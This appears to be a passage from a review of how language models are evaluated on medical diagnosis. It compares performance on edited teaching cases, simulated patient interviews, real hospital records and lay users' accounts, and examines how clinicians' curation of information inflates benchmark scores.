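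Real cases give the same general result. *Grounding Large Language Model in Clinical Diagnostics* introduced ClinDiag, a set of 4,421 cases from 32 specialties in which a model must take the history, choose the examination and tests, and then diagnose. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, did well when they only had to answer diagnostic questions, but all of them did worse and made many clinical errors when they had to go through the whole procedure.

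### Unasked questions and scattered answers

Johri and colleagues also ran two further versions of each case, which help to explain the drop. In one, the model saw only the patient's first description of the symptoms and couldn't ask anything. In the other, a language model condensed the finished conversation into one paragraph that read like a vignette, and the tested model answered from that paragraph. GPT-4 scored as follows:

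| What GPT-4 had | Four options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary contains only what the patient revealed, so comparing it with the conversation shows how much accuracy GPT-4 lost because the facts were scattered over many turns. It lost 4.2 points with options and 0.8 points without them, and the smaller difference could be chance. Scattering therefore explains at most a fifth of GPT-4's drop.

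The rest of the drop is the gap between the summary and the full vignette, which was 15.1 points with options and 21.4 without. Most of that gap presumably comes from facts that never came up, but some may come from wording, since the simulated patient spoke in lay terms and the summary may have kept them.

The bottom row shows how much of the full vignette's benefit each model recovered by asking its own questions. With answer options, GPT-4 scored 30 points higher on the full vignette than on the patient's opening description. It gained 10.7 of those points, or 36%, by asking questions, and the share in free text was 37%. GPT-3.5 recovered 14% with options and 18% without. For the Mistral model, asking questions lowered multiple-choice accuracy by two points. Models that knew more medicine also seem to have been better at finding out what they needed, which suggests that the drop in accuracy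 when models gather the findings themselves should shrink as models improve.

To see whether GPT-4 had failed to ask for information or the patient had failed to give it, dermatologists reviewed 180 of the conversations about skin diseases, 45 from each of the four models. GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, Llama 2 in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and the Mistral model in 9%. In only 53% of GPT-4's conversations did the information collected point to a single most likely diagnosis by the time the model stopped asking. In the others, GPT-4 gave a diagnosis while several diseases were still plausible.

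The simulated patient's answers were almost always accurate when the vignette covered the question, and they were relevant and complete 94% of the time. Most incomplete answers came when the model asked several things at once. Questions that the vignette didn't cover caused more trouble, because the simulated patient either had no information or denied the symptom. For example, if a vignette omits fever because its author didn't think it worth mentioning, the simulated patient may deny having one, and the model may then rule out an infection that the patient in the case really has. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may have made the models look worse than they were.

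CRAFT-MD also had no separate source of examination findings or test results. The model was instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history. If the vignette reported a blood count, the simulated patient might never mention it, and most real patients wouldn't either. A doctor would look it up, so this part of the drop isn't evidence about curation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the CRAFT-MD method with questions from neurosurgery board exams and again found lower accuracy in conversation. Accuracy improved when a second agent gave the model structured access to objective clinical data. But the JAMA study provided such an agent from the start and still found large drops, so missing test results can't be the whole explanation.

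Johri and colleagues also tested GPT-4V on 74 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, chosen because the diagnosis depends heavily on the picture. They included a text-only run, which Sheng and colleagues' study of the same series lacked. GPT-4V scored 84.2% with the image, the vignette and four options. Without the image it scored 78.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in such a small set. When GPT-4V kept the image but had to interview a patient instead of reading the vignette, it scored 49.2%. Replacing the vignette with an interview lowered accuracy by 35 points, compared with 5.5 for removing the image, so for this 2023 model, at least, the "image" challenge was mainly a test of reading the editor's text.

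#### Training a model to ask

If a model does badly in conversation because it asks the wrong questions, training should help. *Grounding Large Language Model in Clinical Diagnostics* describes ClinDiag-GPT, a model trained on more than 8,000 real cases to collect information as clinicians do. Its statistical appendix, *Supplementary File 1. Statistical Analysis Results*, compares this model with the six others. ClinDiag-GPT's accuracy didn't differ significantly from any of theirs on static questions, but it was significantly more accurate than all six in the full diagnostic procedure.

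Training improved how well the model worked through a case but did not detectably change how well it answered questions about a finished one. The untrained models had therefore probably failed to obtain information that was in the interactive cases, since a lack of information in those cases would not easily explain the improvement on its own. ClinDiag-GPT may also have learned patterns specific to this test environment, which would raise its score without making it better at diagnosing patients.

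For rare diseases, however, it didn't differ significantly from any of the six. There may have been too few rare cases to detect a difference. Or perhaps a model can't ask the right questions about a disease it has learned little about, even if it interviews well. Mrs Doyle's doctor, for example, asked about chewing because she already suspected arteritis.

### Handing over the case in stages

Researchers can also start a model with little information and reveal the case piece by piece, without requiring it to ask for anything. This tests only the effect of having more or less of the text, without the problems of interviewing.

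Buckley and colleagues divided the case presentations from the 377 conferences in CPC-Bench into events, which are stretches of text that describe the patient at one time and place, such as the months at home before admission. The cases had about eight events on average. GPT-4o and o3 listed ten possible diagnoses after each of up to five rounds.

After the first event, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 35) and GPT-4o 15 (9 to 22), which implies rates of about 55% and 39%. Some conferences have fewer than five events, so the later figures may describe a slightly different mix of cases.

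The two models were three points apart at the start and about 16 points apart at the end, because o3, the better model, gained much more from the additional text. This fits the idea that stronger models make more use of what an editor has chosen to report, but o3 may just be better at reasoning from ordinary medical facts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Every event also comes from the finished article, so a sentence about Mrs Doyle's months at home would be there because someone who knew about the arteritis thought those months worth describing.

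Most of the 28-point gain would probably appear with uncurated text as well, because doctors know more about a patient by the fifth week in hospital than on the first morning. To measure the effect of curation with this method, researchers would have to reveal the hospital's own notes at the same five moments and compare the two curves.

### The model that did better by asking

In SDBench, o3 gathered its own information and diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases, while GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3%. Twenty-one physicians, who used the same Gatekeeper through a chat window, averaged 19.9%.

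This appears to contradict the studies in which conversation lowered accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' static test, o3 solved 43.0% of 302 CPCs with one attempt. If the two scores were comparable, starting with three sentences instead of the whole presentation would have nearly doubled o3's accuracy.

Results from static CPCs and SDBench aren't comparable, mainly because the two tests end at different points. A static CPC stops before the decisive test. SDBench's Gatekeeper has the entire article and will reveal even a finding that settles the diagnosis, provided the model orders the exact test that produced it. The static version of Mrs Doyle's case ends just before the biopsy. In SDBench, a model would still have to suspect arteritis, but it could then order the biopsy to check, and try something else if the result was normal.

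The spending figures fit this explanation. Off-the-shelf models that ordered few tests scored between 30% and 50%, while those that ordered many scored 70% to 79%. The second group spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case, with o3 the most expensive at $7,850. More capable models may also be more thorough, so the extra tests may not account for all of the difference.

The grading differs too. SDBench accepts a diagnosis that misses a secondary detail, and its Judge is the same model that scored best. The Gatekeeper also supplies invented results, which no static CPC contains.

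#### The physicians in SDBench

The comparison between o3 and the physicians is fairer in one respect, because both could order the decisive test. However, the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, published in 2024 and 2025, while o3's 78.6% covers all 304. This difference probably doesn't inflate o3's score, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would refer most such patients to a specialist. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the published cases are easy to find. There is no similar way to stop a language model from using what it has memorized, although most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each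 case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests at a cost of $2,963. The most accurate physician got 41% of cases right, a lower score than GPT-4o's.

The result reasonably suggests that o3 was far better than an unaided generalist at investigating NEJM cases through a chat window. It doesn't show how much either depended on the editing, because neither worked on unedited versions of the same cases.

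A case in SDBench also shows how much the questions matter. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 treated a toxic reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO, a system built by the same researchers, has o3 play a panel of five doctors who challenge one another. Its questions included whether the patient had drunk any hand sanitizer. He admitted it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795.

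Both versions of o3 had access to the same case file, but only the version with the panel asked about the hand sanitizer. If an editor had mentioned it in the opening paragraph, plain o3 would not have needed to ask. Across all 304 cases, the panel raised o3's accuracy only slightly, from 78.6% to 81.9%, so plain o3 can't have missed many decisive questions. The panel's main benefit was cutting the cost of tests by about 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

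### Results with 2026 models

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated patients. A model could use up to 32 steps to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of patients correctly, and GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly.

Fang and colleagues then gave five models a written intake summary instead, which listed the complaint, its severity and duration, medical and family history, medications and allergies. Three of the models did better when they had to talk to the patient than when they read the summary: GPT-5.4 by 12.9 points, GPT-5.4-mini by 8.7 and GPT-4o-mini by 2.4. The two DeepSeek models did much worse when they had to talk to the patient, with DeepSeek-v4-pro falling from 63.9% to 29.4% and DeepSeek-v4-flash from 64.2% to 18.0%.

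GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points because the consultation gave it access to more information than the intake summary did. That summary resembles the form a patient fills in before an appointment, and it lacks the examination findings and test results that a teaching case would contain. The gain therefore doesn't mean that conversation is easier than reading a curated case. In the JAMA study and CRAFT-MD, the written version already contained everything, so a conversation could only lose information. Whether interaction raises or lowers a score depends heavily on how complete the written alternative is.

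The DeepSeek results show that a drop in accuracy may have little to do with the medical content. DeepSeek-v4-pro was about three points behind GPT-5.4 on the intake summary but 51 points behind in conversation. It raised 87.8% of the topics that clinicians considered essential, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, so asking too little about the history can't explain its failure. It completed all the required tests and other actions in only 13.8% of cases, but GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of the patients despite doing so in only 8.7%. More likely, the DeepSeek models handled the conversation itself badly, for instance by losing track of what they had learned or failing to record a usable diagnosis.

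Fang and colleagues also counted how often a model did everything the clinicians required: make the right diagnosis, ask every essential question, take every required action and break none of the case's rules. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, at 29.4% of cases. It asked about an average of 89.9% of the essential topics but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. Models therefore often reached the right answer without the evidence a clinician would have wanted. Perhaps the clinicians asked for more than they needed, or the patients' symptoms made the diagnosis clear early.

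#### Does the simulated patient matter?

Fang and colleagues repeated 50 of the cases with four language models playing the patient. The ranking of the tested models stayed broadly the same, although the top-ranked model changed. This consistency is useful for comparing models but less helpful for measuring the effect of curation, which depends on the size of the scores. A more talkative patient could raise every model's score without changing the order.

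Thirty clinicians also rated the simulated conversations, which were mixed with reference conversations from an existing collection. On a five-point scale for how human the patient seemed, the simulated patients averaged 3.76 and the reference patients 3.45. These ratings show that the simulated patients sound plausible, but not whether a real woman with arteritis would have mentioned her jaw symptoms.

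Differences in scores between interactive tests can be far larger than the drops in accuracy they are designed to measure. GPT-4o, answering in free text, scored 20.7% on the JAMA conversations, 34.2% on AgentClinic, 49.3% on SDBench and 66.4% on KlinikeBench. The cases, simulated patients, available medical tests and marking all differ, and the version of GPT-4o may too, so none of these figures can be taken as GPT-4o's accuracy without curation.

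### The edited case behind the simulated patient

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* claims that the Gatekeeper removes the spoilers and hindsight bias that teaching cases often contain. It removes the most obvious ones, since the model no longer sees a page on which every finding points the same way, but the opening summary still comes from the edited article. One summary describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever, failing lungs, shadows on his scans and a high hematocrit of 56.9% (the share of his blood made up of red cells). He must have had dozens of other test results by then. A model can infer before asking anything that the country and the hematocrit matter, because the summary includes them.

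A simulated patient's answers can also reveal which findings the author chose to include. In the invented cat example, a simulated patient who knows only what is in the written case, and denies everything else, would answer a question about pets with "yes" if the author mentioned a cat and "no" otherwise. A "yes" would therefore raise the probability of disease to about 21%, as the author's mention of the cat did, whereas a real cat owner's "yes" would raise it only to about 3%.

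Converting a written case to an interactive one hides the findings the editor selected until the model asks about them, but they are just as informative once revealed. A model that goes through a long checklist could collect most of them with very few distractions, because the simulated patient lacks the irrelevant details a real patient might mention, such as a bad knee or a sister who moved in. Gatekeepers that invent missing details make the selected findings less informative only if they sometimes invent the same clues, such as owning a cat, for patients who don't have the disease.

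The drop in accuracy from vignette to conversation can overstate or understate the effect of curation. It overstates the effect when part of the drop comes from a clumsy simulator, a turn limit or a model that can't keep track of a dialogue. It understates the effect because the interactive version still benefits from the author's choice of findings. These errors may not cancel out, and no study here measured both.

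KlinikeBench's patients are, if anything, more curated than those in a CPC. The clinicians started from a disease, picked symptoms from databases of diseases and their typical findings, and added details to distinguish it from competing diagnoses. They also drew on published case reports. A language model helped with the writing, and the clinicians revised the result until the simulated consultation worked. Real patients with the same disease would often lack the typical findings and have a few that belong to another condition. The best models' 90.7% accuracy was measured on patients designed around a known diagnosis.

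The patients in SDBench were real, but the NEJM chose their cases for difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint that would have gone away on its own. A model that always looks for something serious and unusual is therefore not penalized there, but in family practice it would order many needless biopsies.

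## Diagnosis from hospital charts and patients' own accounts

Unlike the cases in KlinikeBench and SDBench, hospital records cover whoever came through the door, and nobody has rewritten them for teaching.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 people with abdominal pain who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. All turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The rules for using the records prohibited sending them to OpenAI or Google, so the researchers tested five open models built on Meta's Llama 2.

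On 80 of these patients, four hospital doctors averaged about 89% accuracy, and the models scored 16 to 25 points lower. The doctors and the models read the same information, so the gap reflects how well each used it. Three of the models also took a version of the test in which they had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. Across all 2,400 patients, their accuracy fell to 46% to 55% in this version, compared with 59% to 68% when they received all the information.

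The researchers used real patients' records but prepared the text extensively. They took each history and physical examination from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay. They dropped patients who had no recorded examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging, and patients whose history already named the disease. They kept only the first result of any repeated blood test. They also cut the radiologists' conclusions, which often gave the diagnosis, and replaced any remaining mention of it with a blank. When the models received everything at once, the researchers limited the laboratory results to tests that guidelines for the four diseases recommend.

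Some of these steps made the task harder and others made it easier. Removing a radiologist's conclusion took away a strong clue, but the description of the scan remained. For 791 of the 957 patients with appendicitis, radiologists had written there that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. The histories may also have contained some hindsight, since Zhu and colleagues' models did much better with discharge notes than with arrival records.

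Even after this tidying, the models had trouble with the amount of information. They usually did best with the history and only one kind of result. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it read the history and laboratory results than when it also had examination findings and scans. Removing normal laboratory results generally helped too. One reason may be that these models were bad at reading laboratory results. When Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat blood test results with their normal ranges, it recognised only 26.5% of low values as low.

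Editing therefore helped these models, as one would expect if clutter mainly harms weaker models. But the most useful type of test result depended on the disease. Llama 2 Chat did better on cholecystitis when given only the imaging reports, and better on pancreatitis when given only the blood tests. To choose the most helpful results to keep, an editor would have to know or guess the diagnosis first, and the shortened record would then pass that guess on to the model.

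Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. A reasoning model from late 2024 did much better on records from the same hospital, with far less preparation.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The *Science* paper that reports o1-preview's results on CPCs also includes an experiment with real emergency department records. Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o with two experienced internists on the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

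An earlier preprint by Brodeur and colleagues explains how they chose the patients and what the readers saw. They drew cases at random from a two-week period, among people whom the hospital went on to admit to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. They copied text directly from the electronic record at three points:

| Point in care | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival, vital signs, urgency score, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis |
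| Emergency doctor's assessment | The doctor's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports |
| Admission | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan |

The models and the internists received the same text and wrote a differential diagnosis at each point. Software then extracted the disease names, spelled out abbreviations and kept the first five, so that style and length would not reveal who had written a list. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. When they were asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. These two physicians had also determined each patient's final diagnosis by reading the entire record, including follow-up visits.

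A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The patient numbers here are calculated from the percentages in the article. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. The preprint reports 79 patients and slightly lower percentages for o1 and both physicians, but the pattern is the same.

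The two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so the scoring was less precise than the decimals suggest. The raters didn't know which lists were o1's, so their disagreements shouldn't systematically favour it. But the disagreements add noise to a comparison in which a ten-point lead is about eight patients.

### What the nurses and doctors had already done

o1 found the diagnosis, or something close to it, more often than two internists who read the same notes, even though nobody had picked these patients because their cases were instructive, arranged their histories with the answer in mind or taken out distractions. The records were also private, so o1 is unlikely to have memorized them. This suggests that o1 doesn't need teaching-quality text to diagnose well. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors and one of the two raters, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning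 Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance was more than an artifact of vignettes and held up on real clinical data.

That conclusion is well supported for editing done with hindsight, but it doesn't extend to the curation clinicians do before anyone knows the diagnosis.

Suppose Mrs Doyle had gone to an emergency department instead of her family doctor. The triage nurse asks what brought her in, hears about the headache, the glasses, the knee and the sister, and writes "72F, headache 5/52, scalp tender, no visual loss" (5/52 means five weeks). The note is hurried and too rough for a journal, but the nurse has already interviewed the patient, decided which complaint matters and checked her vision, and the model starts from that note. By the second point in the experiment, an emergency doctor has also taken a history, examined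 the patient and ordered tests.

The chart is therefore already curated, even though nobody wrote it for teaching. Rodman made a similar point in the same interview, describing language models as "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources", or at collecting it verbally from a patient. He considered them poor at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, phoning other people and noticing hesitation in a voice.

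The records were also fairly short, since they covered only the first part of each patient's stay. Rodman acknowledged in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Such a chart contains repeated notes, abandoned theories and results that no longer matter, and the experiment didn't test whether o1 could find the relevant parts.

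Brodeur and colleagues warn that cleaned-up cases may inflate scores, and this concern applies to several of the paper's other tests. They suggest that more faithful tests could use material from "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A recording of Mrs Doyle's visit would preserve her remark about toast, but it would still contain only the answers to questions that somebody had asked.

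The paper's two kinds of case give only weak evidence about the effect of curation. On 70 CPCs, o1-preview named the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, against 81.6% for o1 on the emergency patients at admission. The seven-point gap is hard to interpret because the models were different versions, the emergency lists stopped at five diagnoses, and the CPC patients had rarer diseases.

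#### Replies to the study

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the paper excellent but objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He pointed out that the readers had written second opinions from records and had made no decisions about patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same in the paper, calling the experiment a proof of concept and noting that emergency doctors often care more about who needs treatment first than about the exact diagnosis.

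Another reply, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* by allenlimd, criticises the scoring of a different experiment in the paper, on managing patients in five written cases. Answers gained points for each correct item and lost none for wrong or excessive ones, so a long answer could score higher than a focused one.

The objection applies only weakly to the emergency patients. No list had more than five diagnoses, so o1 couldn't gain an advantage by listing twenty. But a list earned full credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on it, and wrong diagnoses were not penalized. A physician who listed only the three diseases worth pursuing would have been at a disadvantage against a model that always listed five. Top-1 accuracy would show whether this mattered, but the article doesn't report it for these patients.

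### Why the lead was smallest at admission

o1's average lead over the two physicians was 14.5 percentage points at triage, 15.1 after the emergency doctor's assessment and 7.2 at admission. The paper describes the gap as widest at triage, which is true for Physician 1, but Physician 2 was furthest behind after the emergency doctor's assessment.

Between triage and admission, the clinical work in the record raised o1's total by 11 patients, compared with 18 for Physician 1 and 15 for Physician 2. By this measure, the physicians benefited more from their colleagues' work than o1 did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if o1 depended on that work more than a physician does. It would then have struggled most, relative to the physicians, at triage, when it had only a nurse's note and a few measurements.

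A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, because high scores all round leave less room for anyone to lead. The ceiling was probably below 100%, since the final diagnosis came from the whole record, including tests and visits after admission. If the admission notes were not enough to diagnose 10% of the patients, a perfect reader would have scored only about 8 points higher than o1.

One way to allow for this is to compare odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and wrong about 25, so its odds were 2.04. Dividing by each physician's odds gives these ratios:

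| Point in care | o1 against Physician 1 | o1 against Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.65 | 2.04 |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 1.62 | 2.36 |
| Admission | 1.18 | 1.92 |

Against Physician 2, the ratio hardly changed between triage and admission, so limited room for further improvement could explain nearly all of the narrowing. Against Physician 1, the ratio fell from 1.65 to 1.18, but it would have been 1.66 at admission if o1 had correctly diagnosed two more patients and Physician 1 two fewer. There are too few data to tell whether the model's advantage really declined as more information was added to the record.

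The content of the record might also have made the scores more similar. By the time of admission, the notes included the admitting team's assessment. A reader who adopted that assessment would score as well as the team, regardless of what the reader could have worked out alone.

The physicians may have scored low at triage partly because the task was unfamiliar. An internist who receives a nurse's four-line note would normally go and talk to the patient. Brodeur and colleagues' result supports the claim that o1 is better than physicians at listing plausible diseases from a few lines of text, but it doesn't show that o1 would outperform a physician who could also question the patient.

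### Lay people as go-betweens

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom with no medical training describe a case to a model without a nurse or doctor (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary situations at home. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets an extremely bad headache. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain each one. Participants then read a scenario as if it were happening to them and decided what to do and which conditions might be responsible. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

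The researchers also gave the models the full scenario, with no person in between. The comparison therefore holds the cases and the models constant and changes who supplies the information:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models scored about 26 points lower when the information came through a lay person. The participants' final answers were much worse still. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition with any of the three models, and the control group did significantly better. Curation doesn't explain this further drop, because a model had often mentioned a relevant condition that the participant either didn't recognise as the right one or left out.

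The 26 points are closer to a curation effect, because the doctors' full text contained details that some participants never passed on. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other nine.

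Missing details are only part of the explanation. When the models read the scenario directly, the researchers asked them for the relevant conditions. Participants often asked something narrower, such as whether stress could be the cause, and a model that answers that question may never mention the right disease. Models also focused on incidental details, much as the models in MedDistractQA followed irrelevant ones. In one conversation, a model expanded on "Saudi Arabia", which was not central to the scenario. Two people who described the student's headache in very similar messages got opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the symptoms suggested bleeding around the brain.

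The drop could also understate what real patients lose, because the participants started from a written case. Doctors had already chosen which symptoms to mention, and a participant who copied the scenario into the chat would have passed on everything they chose. A real Mrs Doyle has no such text and doesn't know that her jaw matters. But she could comb her hair to answer a question about her scalp, while a participant can't answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. Real patients also have a stronger reason to be thorough than participants who are paid £2.25.

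Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. These results are a reason for caution about all studies in which a language model played the patient. A simulated patient seems to be a more competent go-between than a person, so those studies may understate how much a model's accuracy drops without a clinician's summary.

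The three models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask more and better questions. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would narrow or widen the gap with real users, since higher scores on the full text don't guarantee that users will supply the facts.

### Patients who describe their own illness

A system that interviews patients could recover some of what they leave out. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real patients at a primary care clinic, also part of Beth Israel Deaconess. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician.

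This AMIE shares a name with the system that McDuff and colleagues tested on CPCs, but it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 without extra medical training. It kept a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of facts it still needed, and used these to choose its questions. Before giving its opinion, it told the patient what it had understood and asked for corrections. A doctor watched every chat on a shared screen and was ready to stop it, but never had to.

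Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list, which had up to seven entries, contained that diagnosis or something very close to it for 88 patients (90%). The match was among the first three entries for 73 patients (75%) and came first for 55 (56%).

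No clinician had interviewed these patients for AMIE or summarized their complaints, so the result is the strongest evidence here that a model can diagnose patients without a clinician's account, at least when their problems are ordinary. However, several features of the study make the 90% hard to interpret.

#### How the clinicians' diagnoses depended on AMIE

The clinicians received a transcript of the chat, with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient. They completed a survey after 60 of the visits, and had been able to read the material before 44 of them. In 57% of those 44 visits, they thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did.

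For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. The final diagnosis was then a clinician's judgement, and the complaint often went away without further investigation. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain, the clinician read that and agreed, and the pain stopped a week later, the clinician would record muscle strain in the chart. AMIE would then be marked correct for a diagnosis it had influenced. The three internists didn't look at AMIE's output, but this couldn't remove its influence because they relied on charts written by people who had seen it.

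AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. AMIE may have influenced the clinicians, or the 52 patients may have had complaints that were easier to diagnose. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues report that accuracy remained high in the 46 confirmed cases, where a laboratory result or scan gives some protection against such influence.

They also had other physicians compare AMIE's lists with the clinicians' without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality. The clinicians had examined or at least spoken to the patient and could also use AMIE's list, so this comparison doesn't show how well either would have done alone.

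#### Who took part

The clinic had already screened these patients to some extent. Staff had checked that nobody needed emergency care, and patients could join only if they had a single main complaint. The study excluded known pregnancies and mental health problems. Participants also had to be existing patients who used the clinic's website, spoke mainly English and owned a computer. During the study, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits, and 114 patients started a chat. More than half of all urgent visits were by people over 60, whereas 51% of the participants were under 50.

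A fairly young person with a single complaint has a simpler history than Mrs Doyle, with her headache, knee trouble and sleepless nights. The supervising doctors noticed that older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had many medicines and past illnesses to list.

The complaint that clinic staff record in a chart can differ from what the patient really wants to discuss, as it did for two of the patients who dropped out. Each began a chat and then raised a topic that the study excluded, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A model working only from their charts would have started with the wrong problem.

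#### Why AMIE did better than the chatbots

AMIE found the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, while the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73%. AMIE's interviewing is a possible but unconfirmed explanation for the difference. A system that keeps track of missing facts should depend less on what the patient thinks to say, and the supervising doctors praised AMIE's ability to steer rambling accounts back to the key details. Eight physicians who later rated the conversations found few serious gaps. They judged past illnesses inadequately covered in two cases, family history in four and medicines in one.

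But the studies differ in too many other ways. AMIE used a newer model and listed up to seven diagnoses, while the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. AMIE's patients described their own symptoms, and the two studies defined a correct answer differently. AMIE also tended to have an accurate list early in the chat, before it had asked most of its questions. The first few facts may be enough for many common complaints, in which case skilled interviewing would add little to the score. The same analysis found that AMIE's certainty rose during the chat by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong.

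AMIE also did some curating for the clinicians by turning each chat into a summary. In interviews, clinicians compared its summaries and transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it, and that patients arrived with a more coherent story. If clinics adopt such systems, the charts that later models read will contain histories that an earlier model has selected and worded. Those charts could lack a detail that AMIE never asked about because nobody suspected it mattered, just as a chart now might lack any mention of Mrs Doyle's jaw.

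All three hospital studies used patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, a large teaching hospital. Its nurses and doctors may write fuller or clearer notes than staff elsewhere, so a model that does well with their notes could do worse with sparser ones.

None of these studies includes both a curated and an uncurated version of the same real patient's history, but the AMIE study could be extended to produce them. After the chat, a doctor who hadn't seen the transcript would interview the patient and write a history, leaving out the examination and any opinion about the cause. The same model would then diagnose each patient twice, once from the transcript and once from the doctor's history. Any improvement with the doctor's history would show how much the doctor's questions and choice of facts had contributed without the benefit of hindsight.

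## When the record states the clinician's own suspicion

The emergency records that o1 read included a presumptive diagnosis even at triage, and by admission they contained a whole team's assessment. Mrs Doyle's chart would contain something similar once her doctor wrote "?GCA", shorthand for "could this be giant-cell arteritis?" A reader could then see what the doctor suspected without having to infer it from a test order.

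If a record includes "?GCA" (suspected giant cell arteritis), one model may simply copy the diagnosis onto its list, while another may check it against the headache, scalp and jaw symptoms and find that it fits. Both get the same accuracy score because both name the right disease. If the doctor had written "?tension headache" instead, the first model would copy that too, but the second might find that a tension headache doesn't explain pain on chewing.

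### Referral letters that name the disease

The letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network give some idea of how much a written suspicion matters. Besides CaBot's first choices, Buckley and colleagues counted how often it named the specific disease or gene anywhere in its answer:

| Letters | Disease or gene named |
|---|---|
| All letters | 46 of 72 (63.9%) |
| Network evaluated the patient and made a diagnosis | 13 of 26 (50.0%) |
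| Network only suggested a diagnosis from the records | 33 of 46 (71.7%) |
| Letter didn't mention the diagnosis | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |

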